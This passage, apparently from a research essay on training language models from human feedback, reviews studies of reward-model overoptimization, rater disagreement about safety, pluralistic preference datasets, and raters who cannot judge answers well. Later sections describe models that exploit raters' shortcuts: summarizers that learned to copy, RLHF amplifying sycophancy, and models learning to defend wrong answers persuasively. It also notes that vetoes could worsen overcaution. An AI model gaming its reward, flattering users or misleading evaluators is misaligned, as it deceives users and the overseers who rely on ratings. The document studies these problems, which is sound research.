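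Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Going over the same data four times did not improve the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

In these experiments, the gold score at any given amount of drift was the same with or without the penalty for drift, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their particular settings. But it makes sense that a penalty can limit the damage from a poor reward model without supplying any of the information the model lacks.

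A comparison loses some of its value as the language model changes, so it also matters when developers collect comparisons. If they pause training partway, have raters compare the latest outputs and train a new reward model, the new one covers the kinds of output that the language model now produces. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting a training run into $m$ such rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log m$. Meta did something similar for Llama 2, collecting new comparisons every week, because Touvron and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the chat model changes.

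The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is that the gold model was right by definition, so the experiment shows only what happens when a reward model fails to match its labels. With human raters, the labels also differ from what people actually want, and Gao and colleagues say that their setup does not capture this. No number of extra comparisons from the same raters would remove that difference.

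### From 600 comparisons to 300,000

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They too had a model supply the labels, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 candidate answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any number of candidates. This is the gain available to a developer who stops optimizing at exactly the right point.

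The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this function accounted for 99.2% of the variation among ten models trained on different amounts of data, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

With natural logarithms, the function is 2.53 at 600 comparisons and 3.55 at 300,000, so multiplying the data by 500 adds about 1.02 units. A further hundredfold increase, to 30 million comparisons, adds about 0.60. On average, each new comparison in the second expansion adds about 1/170 as much as each one in the first. To gain another 1.02 units after the first 300,000 comparisons, the developer would need about 1.2 billion. These are units of the function, not of safety, and both 30 million and 1.2 billion comparisons are far outside the range that the experiment tested.

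The theory behind the formula explains why returns fall so fast. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ outputs, and in the simplified model the developer learns nothing about any others, so the developer can at best find the best output among those. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 outputs is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The gain from having a hundred times as many outputs is this small because outputs far above the mean are very rare.

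Drift sets a second limit. If $K$ is the amount of drift the developer allows and $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality. The smaller of the two quantities sets the ceiling. More comparisons are of little use to a developer who barely lets the model change, and letting it change further is of little use, and may do harm, without more comparisons to guide it. Aouad and colleagues conclude that allowed drift should grow in line with the logarithm of the amount of data.

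The theory assumes that the qualities of different outputs are independent, so that learning about one answer reveals nothing about a similar one, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalize. It also assumes normal distributions, but the gold scores were somewhat lopsided for all four prompts the researchers examined. It is reassuring that the curve still fitted experiments with real reward models, but its exact form is less certain than its general shape. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (99.0%). It implies that the hundredfold expansion to 30 million would add 74% as much as the earlier 500-fold one, compared with 59% under the square root. Under either curve, a developer has to multiply the data to get a modest gain.

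The researchers also did some runs with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. The same pattern appeared, with slightly looser fits. This supports the idea that a large dataset can compensate for independent mistakes, but it doesn't test shared mistakes, because the noise was random.

Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest set came from 2 prompts and the largest from 1,000. The curve therefore shows the combined value of more prompts and more comparisons. A developer with one comparison on each of 300,000 prompts might see a different curve, quite possibly a better one. Most importantly, a model supplied all the preferences. The paper leaves tests with human preferences, and tests that actually train the language model, to future work. Its formula is the best available guide to how quickly returns diminish,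 but nobody has shown that it holds for people's judgements of safety.

### What very large datasets improved

Reward models also keep improving for a long time when trained on real human data. Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the comparisons collected for Llama 2 as the dataset grew to more than a million. Accuracy was still rising at the end, and larger models were more accurate for the same amount of data. The researchers took the continued rise as a sign that more annotation would help further.

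This is compatible with steeply diminishing returns, since a curve that grows with the logarithm of the data never goes completely flat. The value of the remaining improvement is also unclear. Llama 2's safety reward model already made few mistakes when the rater had called one output significantly better, but its accuracy fell to 76.3% when the rater had said "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% when the rater was unsure or saw a negligible difference. Most of the room for improvement was in close calls, where raters agree less with one another. Touvron and colleagues say that accuracy matters most on clearly different outputs.

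Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built about 15 million comparisons from votes that people had already cast on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In each pair of answers, they treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on 12 sets of comparisons from other sources.

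Models of every size kept improving with more data on what the researchers call adversarial tests, where the worse answer reads well but contains a factual error, misses the point or is incomplete. The loss on these tests fell as a power of the amount of data. This improvement matters for overoptimization, because a reward model that gives high scores to polished but faulty answers is easy to exploit. On tests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, the larger models improved on more of the tests while the smaller ones improved little or not at all, so extra comparisons evidently help more when a model is already capable in the subject.

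Scores showed no clear trend on subjective tests, which measured agreement with the preferences of a limited number of people or AI judges. Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains this. As training went on, their models gave less weight to features such as length, while some of the tests still gave higher scores to longer or more elaborate answers. If so, the lack of a trend partly reflects flaws in the tests. But it also shows that millions of judgements from one population do not necessarily bring a model closer to the tastes of another.

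The source of the data also mattered, even when the number of pairs was the same. When the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, it scored 84.4 on a common reward-model test with StackExchange data, 77.0 with Reddit data and 69.0 with Quora data. Data from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave a score of 83.3, nearly as high as data from the whole network.

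Training on forum votes can also help when there is less money for paid ratings. After training their models on votes, Wang and colleagues trained them on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. The votes helped most with the smallest dataset, with gains of more than 10% on some tasks.

The study is only partly encouraging for safety. Its adversarial and objective tests covered errors, relevance, code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. Spotting false claims helps in judging medical advice, for instance. But people voting on a technical forum rarely decide whether an assistant should have answered at all, so there is no reason to expect the same improvement in how well a reward model judges dangerous requests.

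### How many judgements it takes to tell two models apart

Ratings also tell developers whether a new model is better than the old one. Small improvements are surprisingly expensive to detect. In $n$ independent comparisons between equally good models, the share of wins for either one varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the true win rate has to be about 3.24 standard deviations from 50%. If $\delta$ is the distance from 50%, then

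$$n \approx \frac{3.24^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies this formula to existing human evaluations. About 66 judgements are enough when a model wins 70% of comparisons, but it takes about 263 at 60%, 1,051 at 55% and roughly 26,000 at 51%. Halving a model's lead over 50% quadruples the number of judgements needed. Ties raise the total further, because the formula counts only judgements in which the rater picked a winner.

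Many comparisons between models are easy by this standard. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' answers. The typical pair was unequal enough that 26 judgements would have settled which was preferred. But six of the 34 pairs had win rates within 10 percentage points of even, and the typical pair among those needed about 500. Successive versions of the same model may well be this close, so finding no significant difference after 300 judgements is weak evidence that they are equally safe.

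Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the difference before paying for a full evaluation. In the paper's example, a model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, which implies a budget of about 731 judgements. A pilot that small is a rough guide at best, because the margin of error on 50 comparisons is about 14 percentage points either way. The true win rate could be 70%, which would require only 66 judgements, or below 50%, which would mean the new model is worse.

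Carefully chosen prompts can make differences between models easier to detect. MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured tasks, generally did this because it showed about a third less variation between prompts than Chatbot Arena for the same pairs of models. But a fixed set represents less of what real users ask.

Correlated errors are a serious problem at this scale. Lee uses the same variance formula as for averaging raters, so the same ceiling applies. If the correlation between judgements is just 0.001, any number of them counts as at most 1,000 independent judgements, fewer than the 1,051 needed to confirm a 55% win rate. Lee checked the Chatbot Arena votes for correlation within prompts and found practically none. This supports the site's error bars, but users there rarely judge the same prompt, and the check could not have detected a habit that voters share across all prompts.

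Safety evaluations often measure a model's rate of unacceptable behavior (its violation rate) rather than its win rate. Under the standard formula for comparing two rates, with the same error risks as before, distinguishing a violation rate of 4% from one of 2% takes about 1,500 prompts per model, and distinguishing 4% from 3% takes about 7,100. Meta's evaluation of Llama 2, with about 2,000 prompts, was large enough to detect the first difference but not the second. Rarer violations require even more prompts, and distinguishing 0.4% from 0.2% takes nearly 16,000 per model. These figures apply if the raters' verdicts are correct and each model gets its own random sample of prompts.

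When raters disagree, a developer also has to decide how many should judge each item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this by simulation, because hardly any public dataset has enough ratings per item to test it directly. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, including those of toxic comments and offensive tweets. They then simulated one model that matched the raters' responses and another that was slightly worse, and checked whether a statistical test could tell the two apart.

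For many common measures, even 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough. With 1,000 items, the researchers needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to detect a difference in mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a model's score and the raters' average. On a fixed budget, they sometimes got the most reliable results by using fewer items and as many as 100 raters per item.

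The best way to divide ratings between more items and more raters per item depends on the measure. Mean absolute error depends on exactly where the raters' average lies, so more raters per item help. If the developer only counts the items on which each model comes closer to the raters, small shifts in the average seldom change the winner, so adding items helps more. Homan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that single labels on more items are better for training, so these results do not imply that training data needs 25 raters per comparison.

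These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice the same person rates many items, and someone who is unusually strict about one conversation is probably strict about the next. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave each one. On a dataset of toxic comments, most measures appeared to need only 500 ratings. When the researchers accounted for raters working through batches of 20 comments, the requirement rose to between 1,000 and 2,500. An evaluation that ignores the fact that each person rates many items can report a significant difference between two models when its data does not support one.

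The second dataset they resampled this way, DICES, is closer to the work of rating chatbots. It consists of 350 conversations, each judged for safety by all 123 raters. When the researchers made one simulated model worse by randomly altering 30% of its responses, they could detect the difference with 1,000 ratings by comparing the models' mean absolute error, but needed 5,000 when they compared how often each model matched the most common verdict. With 20% of responses altered, the first method needed 2,500 ratings, and the second failed even with 50,000. Reducing the raters' judgements to a single verdict discarded most of the information that distinguished the models.

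The successful design with the fewest ratings shows the limits of judging an evaluation by statistical significance. Its 1,000 ratings came from 100 raters per conversation, so they covered only ten conversations. Ten were enough for Pandita and colleagues to tell the two simulated models apart because they had spread the altered responses at random. A real model's safety failures may be concentrated in a few kinds of request, and ten conversations could easily include none of those requests.

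## What if raters disagree about what is safe?

Raters give conflicting safety judgements because some are careless, some understand the instructions differently, and some have different views about what is harmful. A developer who takes a majority vote treats these as the same problem, although they need different remedies.

More raters can cancel out carelessness if it is random. Suppose a fifth of raters click "safe" or "unsafe" at random without reading. If 70% of the attentive raters call an output unsafe, the overall share falls to 66%, and a few extra votes make up for the noise. But if the careless fifth always click "safe", an output that 60% of attentive raters consider unsafe gets only 48% of the votes, so the majority calls it safe. The developer then has to find and remove the careless raters.

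Better instructions help when raters read a rule differently. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language", which leaves unclear whether raters should object to an output that quotes such language for teaching. One extra sentence in the instructions could settle this, whereas adding raters would show only how many people read the rule each way.

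Neither remedy works when raters understand the rule but disagree with it, or disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Clearer instructions may get raters to give the same label, but only because whoever wrote the instructions picked a side. It is often hard to tell whether the rule is unclear or people really disagree, because the rule may have been left vague to avoid choosing.

### A hundred people judging the same conversations

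DICES, the set of 350 conversations that Pandita and colleagues resampled, also shows how much disagreement remains when a large group judges the same material. In each conversation, a user tried to provoke a chatbot. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the US, with similar numbers from several age and ethnic groups, so small groups had more weight than they would in a sample that mirrored the population. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

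The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the verdicts from the remaining 104, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of cases. In nearly all of these, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe.

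With 104 votes per conversation, chance could have changed the majority verdict only where the vote was close. The experts may have recognized harms that other people missed. But they also wrote the company's rating guidelines, so they may have applied a standard that most raters didn't share. Either way, a developer who trained on the majority verdict would teach a model that 30% of these conversations were safe, even though the developer's own experts judged them unsafe.

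The demographic results are harder to interpret. Latine raters agreed with one another most on a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, but White raters agreed most when measured by how many chose the most popular verdict. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits affect judgements of safety more than others, and that a diverse group disagrees more. With only 13 to 25 raters in each ethnic group, the dataset is weak evidence of what any group believes.

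Oesterling and colleagues used the same data to work out why individual raters disagreed. They had a language model mark which features each conversation contained, such as a false claim or a change of subject by the chatbot, and then fitted a short set of rules to each rater's labels. Each rule is a combination of features that makes a conversation unsafe, and a conversation that matches no rule counts as safe. Comparing one person's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels shows where the two differ. The researchers used this method because asking people to explain every choice is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they made a decision.

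Some raters labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. They had apparently misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions would probably fix this. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Instructions can't help with these cases until someone decides whether changing the subject is good enough.

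The researchers also fitted rules to the majority verdict within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a reply about tea for a cough, but less educated raters considered the reply safe. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age or education caused these differences, and single conversations can't show that they did.

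Before studying people, they tested the method on AI annotators, which are language models given the same labelling task. Any two of the five models disagreed on how to label 10–20% of a set of responses about drugs and weapons. People may well disagree more, since earlier studies found that AI annotators disagree less than people do on safety tasks.

### Would experts agree?

Replacing crowd raters with experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 answers to invented messages about mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers. The psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes,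 then separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

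Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation that arises because some raters are stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variation, such as when two raters rank the same answers differently. An ICC of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, and researchers conventionally treat anything below 0.40 as poor agreement.

| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three |
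|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Agreement was poor on every factor and worst on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI system. Interviews explained much of the difference. One psychiatrist, whom the paper calls Expert C, gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so Expert C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Expert A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 on boundaries to 163 of the 170 answers that Expert A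 gave a 4.

Aroyo and colleagues had good reason to remove raters who gave every conversation the same label, but automatic checks for carelessness could also remove careful judgments. A similar check might have thrown out Expert C's boundary scores, even though the interview showed that they followed a clear standard.

Correlations can be low even when raters give similar scores, because if most answers are about equally good, there is little real variation to agree on. The psychiatrists' overall averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. Differences in strictness also matter less in comparisons, since someone who scores every answer a point lower than a colleague may still pick the same one as better. The study is therefore stronger evidence about scores and safety labels than about comparisons. Some of the disagreement would probably remain in comparisons, though, because Expert C might still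 prefer an answer with an explicit reminder when Expert A didn't.

Jafari and colleagues report that answers about suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, although in their data disagreement was slightly higher for answers about hallucinations. On average, scores were 0.602 points from the psychiatrists' mean for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for supporting self-harm, and 0.461 for punishing behavior related to ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

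The researchers think the psychiatrists probably disagreed because they accept different levels of risk and have different views on how directive a chatbot should be. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but the interviews make it plausible. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a cold or generic answer, even a "safe" one, could make a person close the chat and never try again. An answer that does little except urge someone in crisis to call a hotline might satisfy Expert A but not Expert B. The psychiatrists also couldn't find out what a user did next, so no later result could show whose judgement was better.

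Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging experts' scores is a policy choice. If one expert gives a 4 and another gives a 2, the average of 3 reflects neither expert's standard. A chatbot with strict boundaries could discourage people from relying on it too much, but it could also drive away those who have little other support. Whoever decides how to combine the scores is also deciding whether the model will more often allow too much reliance or drive such people away.

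Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more stable. If others varied as these three did, the standard formula for the reliability of an average implies that averaging ratings from about 32 psychiatrists would raise the ICC for boundaries to 0.75, which counts as excellent. A second group of 32 would then produce nearly the same averages. But those averages would still be a compromise between clinical views, and would depend on how many psychiatrists with each view the developer happened to hire.

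The study involved only three psychiatrists, all trained in the US, so it can't show how common these views are. Because each psychiatrist scored every answer only once, it also can't show how consistently they applied their own standards. The researchers present the study as proof that experts can seriously disagree. They recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start and keeping the scores from each approach separate. They also suggest that strong disagreement should trigger more cautious behavior or human review.

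### What averaging does to a minority view

Suppose 80 raters from a majority group and 20 from a minority compare two jokes. Joke A relies on a stereotype about the minority, and joke B doesn't. If 75% of the majority but only 10% of the minority prefer joke A, it wins by 62 votes to 38.

A reward model trained on these votes scores A about 0.49 higher than B, and training the language model then widens the gap. With InstructGPT's drift penalty, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by about 40 billion. Real training may stop far short of that, but the answer that 62% of raters preferred can still become the one the model gives to nearly everyone, including a group in which 90% preferred B.

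Doubling the number of raters without changing the mix leaves A at 62%. If the developer hires equal numbers from each group, A gets only 42.5% and B wins. B also wins if the developer keeps the original 100 raters but compares the jokes by their support in the group that likes each one less, which is 25% for B (in the majority) and 10% for A (in the minority). The raters' opinions are the same in every case, so the result depends on whom the developer hires and how it counts their votes.

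Oesterling and colleagues found signs of this effect in DICES. Most demographic groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The researchers suggest adding underrepresented groups' rules to the majority's, so the combined rules catch outputs any group considers harmful.

This would protect people whose objections a majority vote would ignore, but each added group would make the combined standard stricter. The rules can only add reasons to call something unsafe, so they can't represent a minority that thinks the majority is too cautious. If one group wanted frank information about sex or drugs and others preferred that the model refuse, giving every group a veto would deprive the first group of useful answers. It would probably also worsen the overcaution that Anthropic and Meta encountered.

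### Asking a larger and more varied public

Some projects have deliberately recruited varied groups of raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated replies in about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. The dataset links each rating to information about the rater, so developers can check whose preferences they are using.

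Variety among raters is of limited use if the answers they compare all express similar values, because raters with other values then have no way to show what they want. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a team led by Meta researchers, studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied significantly more than the responses of 21 language models. The researchers therefore generated sets of deliberately different answers and released Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. PRISM and Community Alignment gave developers data to train on, but releasing a dataset doesn't by itself change how any company's model behaves.

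OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use public opinion to revise the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third in the US. They all had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and gave reasons.

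OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% is a rough guide to public support for the Spec, because another model might interpret the document differently. The model was also trained on human preference data, which could have raised the agreement for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

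Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed edits, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI was updating its guidelines on political content. At the time of the announcement, the edits were due to appear in the next version of the Spec, and the survey had not yet led to any measured change in a model.

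The project was designed to find preferences that participants shared, and OpenAI left disagreement among them to future research. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final edits reflected what they had meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up project, recorded more of the disagreement. It released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, some of them written by participants in the same survey. The criteria sometimes conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt, and acknowledge that it often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant views.

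When Hitzig and colleagues tested the two versions on new answers, each matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. The short version did as well as the full one even though it left out conflicting criteria. This is to be expected if the test measures agreement with the crowd as a whole, because leaving out a minority view then barely lowers the score. A developer who looked only at this test could easily conclude that the minority views added no information.

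### Voting on outputs or writing rules

One argument for a larger, more representative crowd is that people affected by AI systems should have a say in how they behave. Such a crowd can be wrong about a medical question and still be a fairer judge of political humor than a company's staff. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that developers often assumed that human preferences were stable, universal and objective. Almost all the work with large language models used crowd workers, and at least 13 papers relied on their own authors for tasks such as writing prompts or principles. Kirk and colleagues call for more open and democratic ways to decide how different people's views shape models, with outside scrutiny.

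Recruiting more people doesn't achieve this if the company still chooses the prompts, writes the instructions and decides what to do with the results. Participants also need to know what they are deciding. For example, OpenAI notes that people in its survey judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a model. A single persuasive political message may also look harmless to a rater, even though a system that sends millions of tailored messages could manipulate an election.

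The alternative is to write down safety rules and apply them consistently, with people or AI systems checking whether outputs comply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents explicit rules as a public reference that people can understand, criticize and help improve. Rules can also protect a minority from being outvoted on each output and account for risks that aren't visible in a single conversation. This is a strong argument for rules on subjects such as weapons, where popular opinion doesn't determine how dangerous a piece of information is.

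But writing a rule doesn't end the disagreement. The psychiatrists all used the same rubric and still differed about what it required. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, then created test items in the corresponding languages. Five AI models judged whether each item broke the relevant rule, and the researchers discarded any item on which fewer than four agreed. People's judgments of a sample of the remaining items matched the AI-assigned labels 81.6% of the time.

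Zhao and colleagues discard contested items, which gives their benchmark cleaner labels but also removes many of the cases where a rule is unclear or people dispute what it should mean. A developer revising its rules would do better to keep those items and ask the public which interpretation it prefers. People would then vote on a rule that applies to many outputs, knowing its likely drawbacks, and raters could go back to checking whether each output follows the rule.

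## What if raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one?

A rule against dangerous medical advice is of little use to a rater who can't tell which advice is dangerous. Such raters judge answers by features that usually accompany a good one, such as length, confidence or agreement with the user. If most of them rely on the same feature, they err in the same direction, and averaging can't remove this shared error. The reward model learns to score the feature highly, and training then makes the language model produce more of it, even in answers that are wrong. This happens even if the reward model predicts the raters' choices accurately.

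### Summarizers that learned to copy

OpenAI ran into this problem in an early attempt to train a language model on human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. For each task, workers supplied by Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times.

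When the same workforce judged the results, a majority of three raters preferred the model's summary to one written by a person for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, though it did skip greetings and other preamble. Raters also preferred the source's first three sentences to the model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

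The raters' preference for copied text was partly reasonable. Ziegler and colleagues had told them to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence usually stays true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model that imitated human-written summaries. This doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied text to summaries by people. The researchers suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copying, which is quick.

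The agreement figures fit this suspicion. Two people choosing at random among four summaries would agree 25% of the time. For Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two raters 46%, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time. Raters agreed with one another more often than with the researchers who designed the task, as they would if they shared a shortcut. On a simpler task, picking the happiest continuation of a story, raters agreed with researchers slightly more often than with each other (44% versus 38%). The pattern is only suggestive, because the margins of error are as large as five percentage points.

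More labels didn't clearly help. The Reddit summarizer trained on 60,000 labels beat a version trained on 15,000 for 79% of posts, but beat a version trained on 30,000 for only 40%. For news, the figures were 47% against the 15,000-label version and 62% against the 30,000-label version. Training runs varied too much for these numbers to show a trend, and the researchers concluded that the quality of the data limited their models more than its quantity did.

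They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it. A high win rate then shows that the model satisfies those raters, but not that they judged the right thing. New raters from the same source won't reveal the problem either if they use the same shortcut.

Copying was hard to catch because it earned excellent ratings. A different failure in the same project was much easier to spot. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so when a bug reversed the reward, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed when training had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to halt a training run.

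### How a small bias becomes a strong habit

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can arise in the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes it worse.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Some possible answers agree with the user and others correct them. Since training at its exact optimum multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, with $r$ again the score and $\beta$ the weight on the drift penalty, adding up the answers in each group gives

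$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{correct}\big]}$$

where the averages on the right are over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy rises whenever the last fraction is greater than 1.

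Suppose that 55% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.2, and that the starting model agrees in 20% of its answers. With a penalty $\beta$ of 0.1, five times InstructGPT's, the odds of agreement rise 7.4-fold and the model agrees 65% of the time. With InstructGPT's penalty, it would agree more than 99.9% of the time at the optimum.

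More raters would only measure the 55% more precisely. The amplification remains even when Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them as well as possible. Training on majority votes would increase the amplification, because the majority in a large enough group of raters would prefer the agreeing answer almost every time.

Raters may not prevent this even if they firmly reject the worst falsehoods. Suppose the agreeing answers come in ten equally likely versions. Raters narrowly prefer nine of them to a correction, again by 55% to 45%, but reject the tenth 95% of the time because its error is obvious. On average, the ten agreeing answers score lower than the correction. Yet with $\beta$ at 0.1, training still raises the odds of agreement 6.7-fold, because it makes the nine subtle falsehoods more likely while nearly eliminating the obvious one. Shapira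 and colleagues find that average scores reliably predict the direction of change only when training is gentle.

The starting model's knowledge gives some protection. If the model agrees with the false belief in only 1 answer in 1,000, then after a 7.4-fold increase in the odds it still agrees in less than 1% of answers.

To see how common the bias is, the researchers tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The answers endorsing the error scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. A reward model then picked the best of several ordinary answers. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher,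 and less often on the rest.

Preference training therefore doesn't always teach sycophancy. On most of these prompts, it would have taught the model to correct the user. The study didn't trace the scores back to individual raters, so some of the bias may come from the reward models' limitations. But a bias towards the user's error on a third of such questions is a serious flaw in a model that people consult about health or legal problems.

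Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They haven't tested this version, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. But the developer can only apply the penalty by knowing which beliefs are false. Developers can easily look up common misconceptions, but they may not know the answers to questions that stump the raters.

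### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Training may also teach a model to defend a wrong answer more persuasively. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with about 150 hours of human evaluation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

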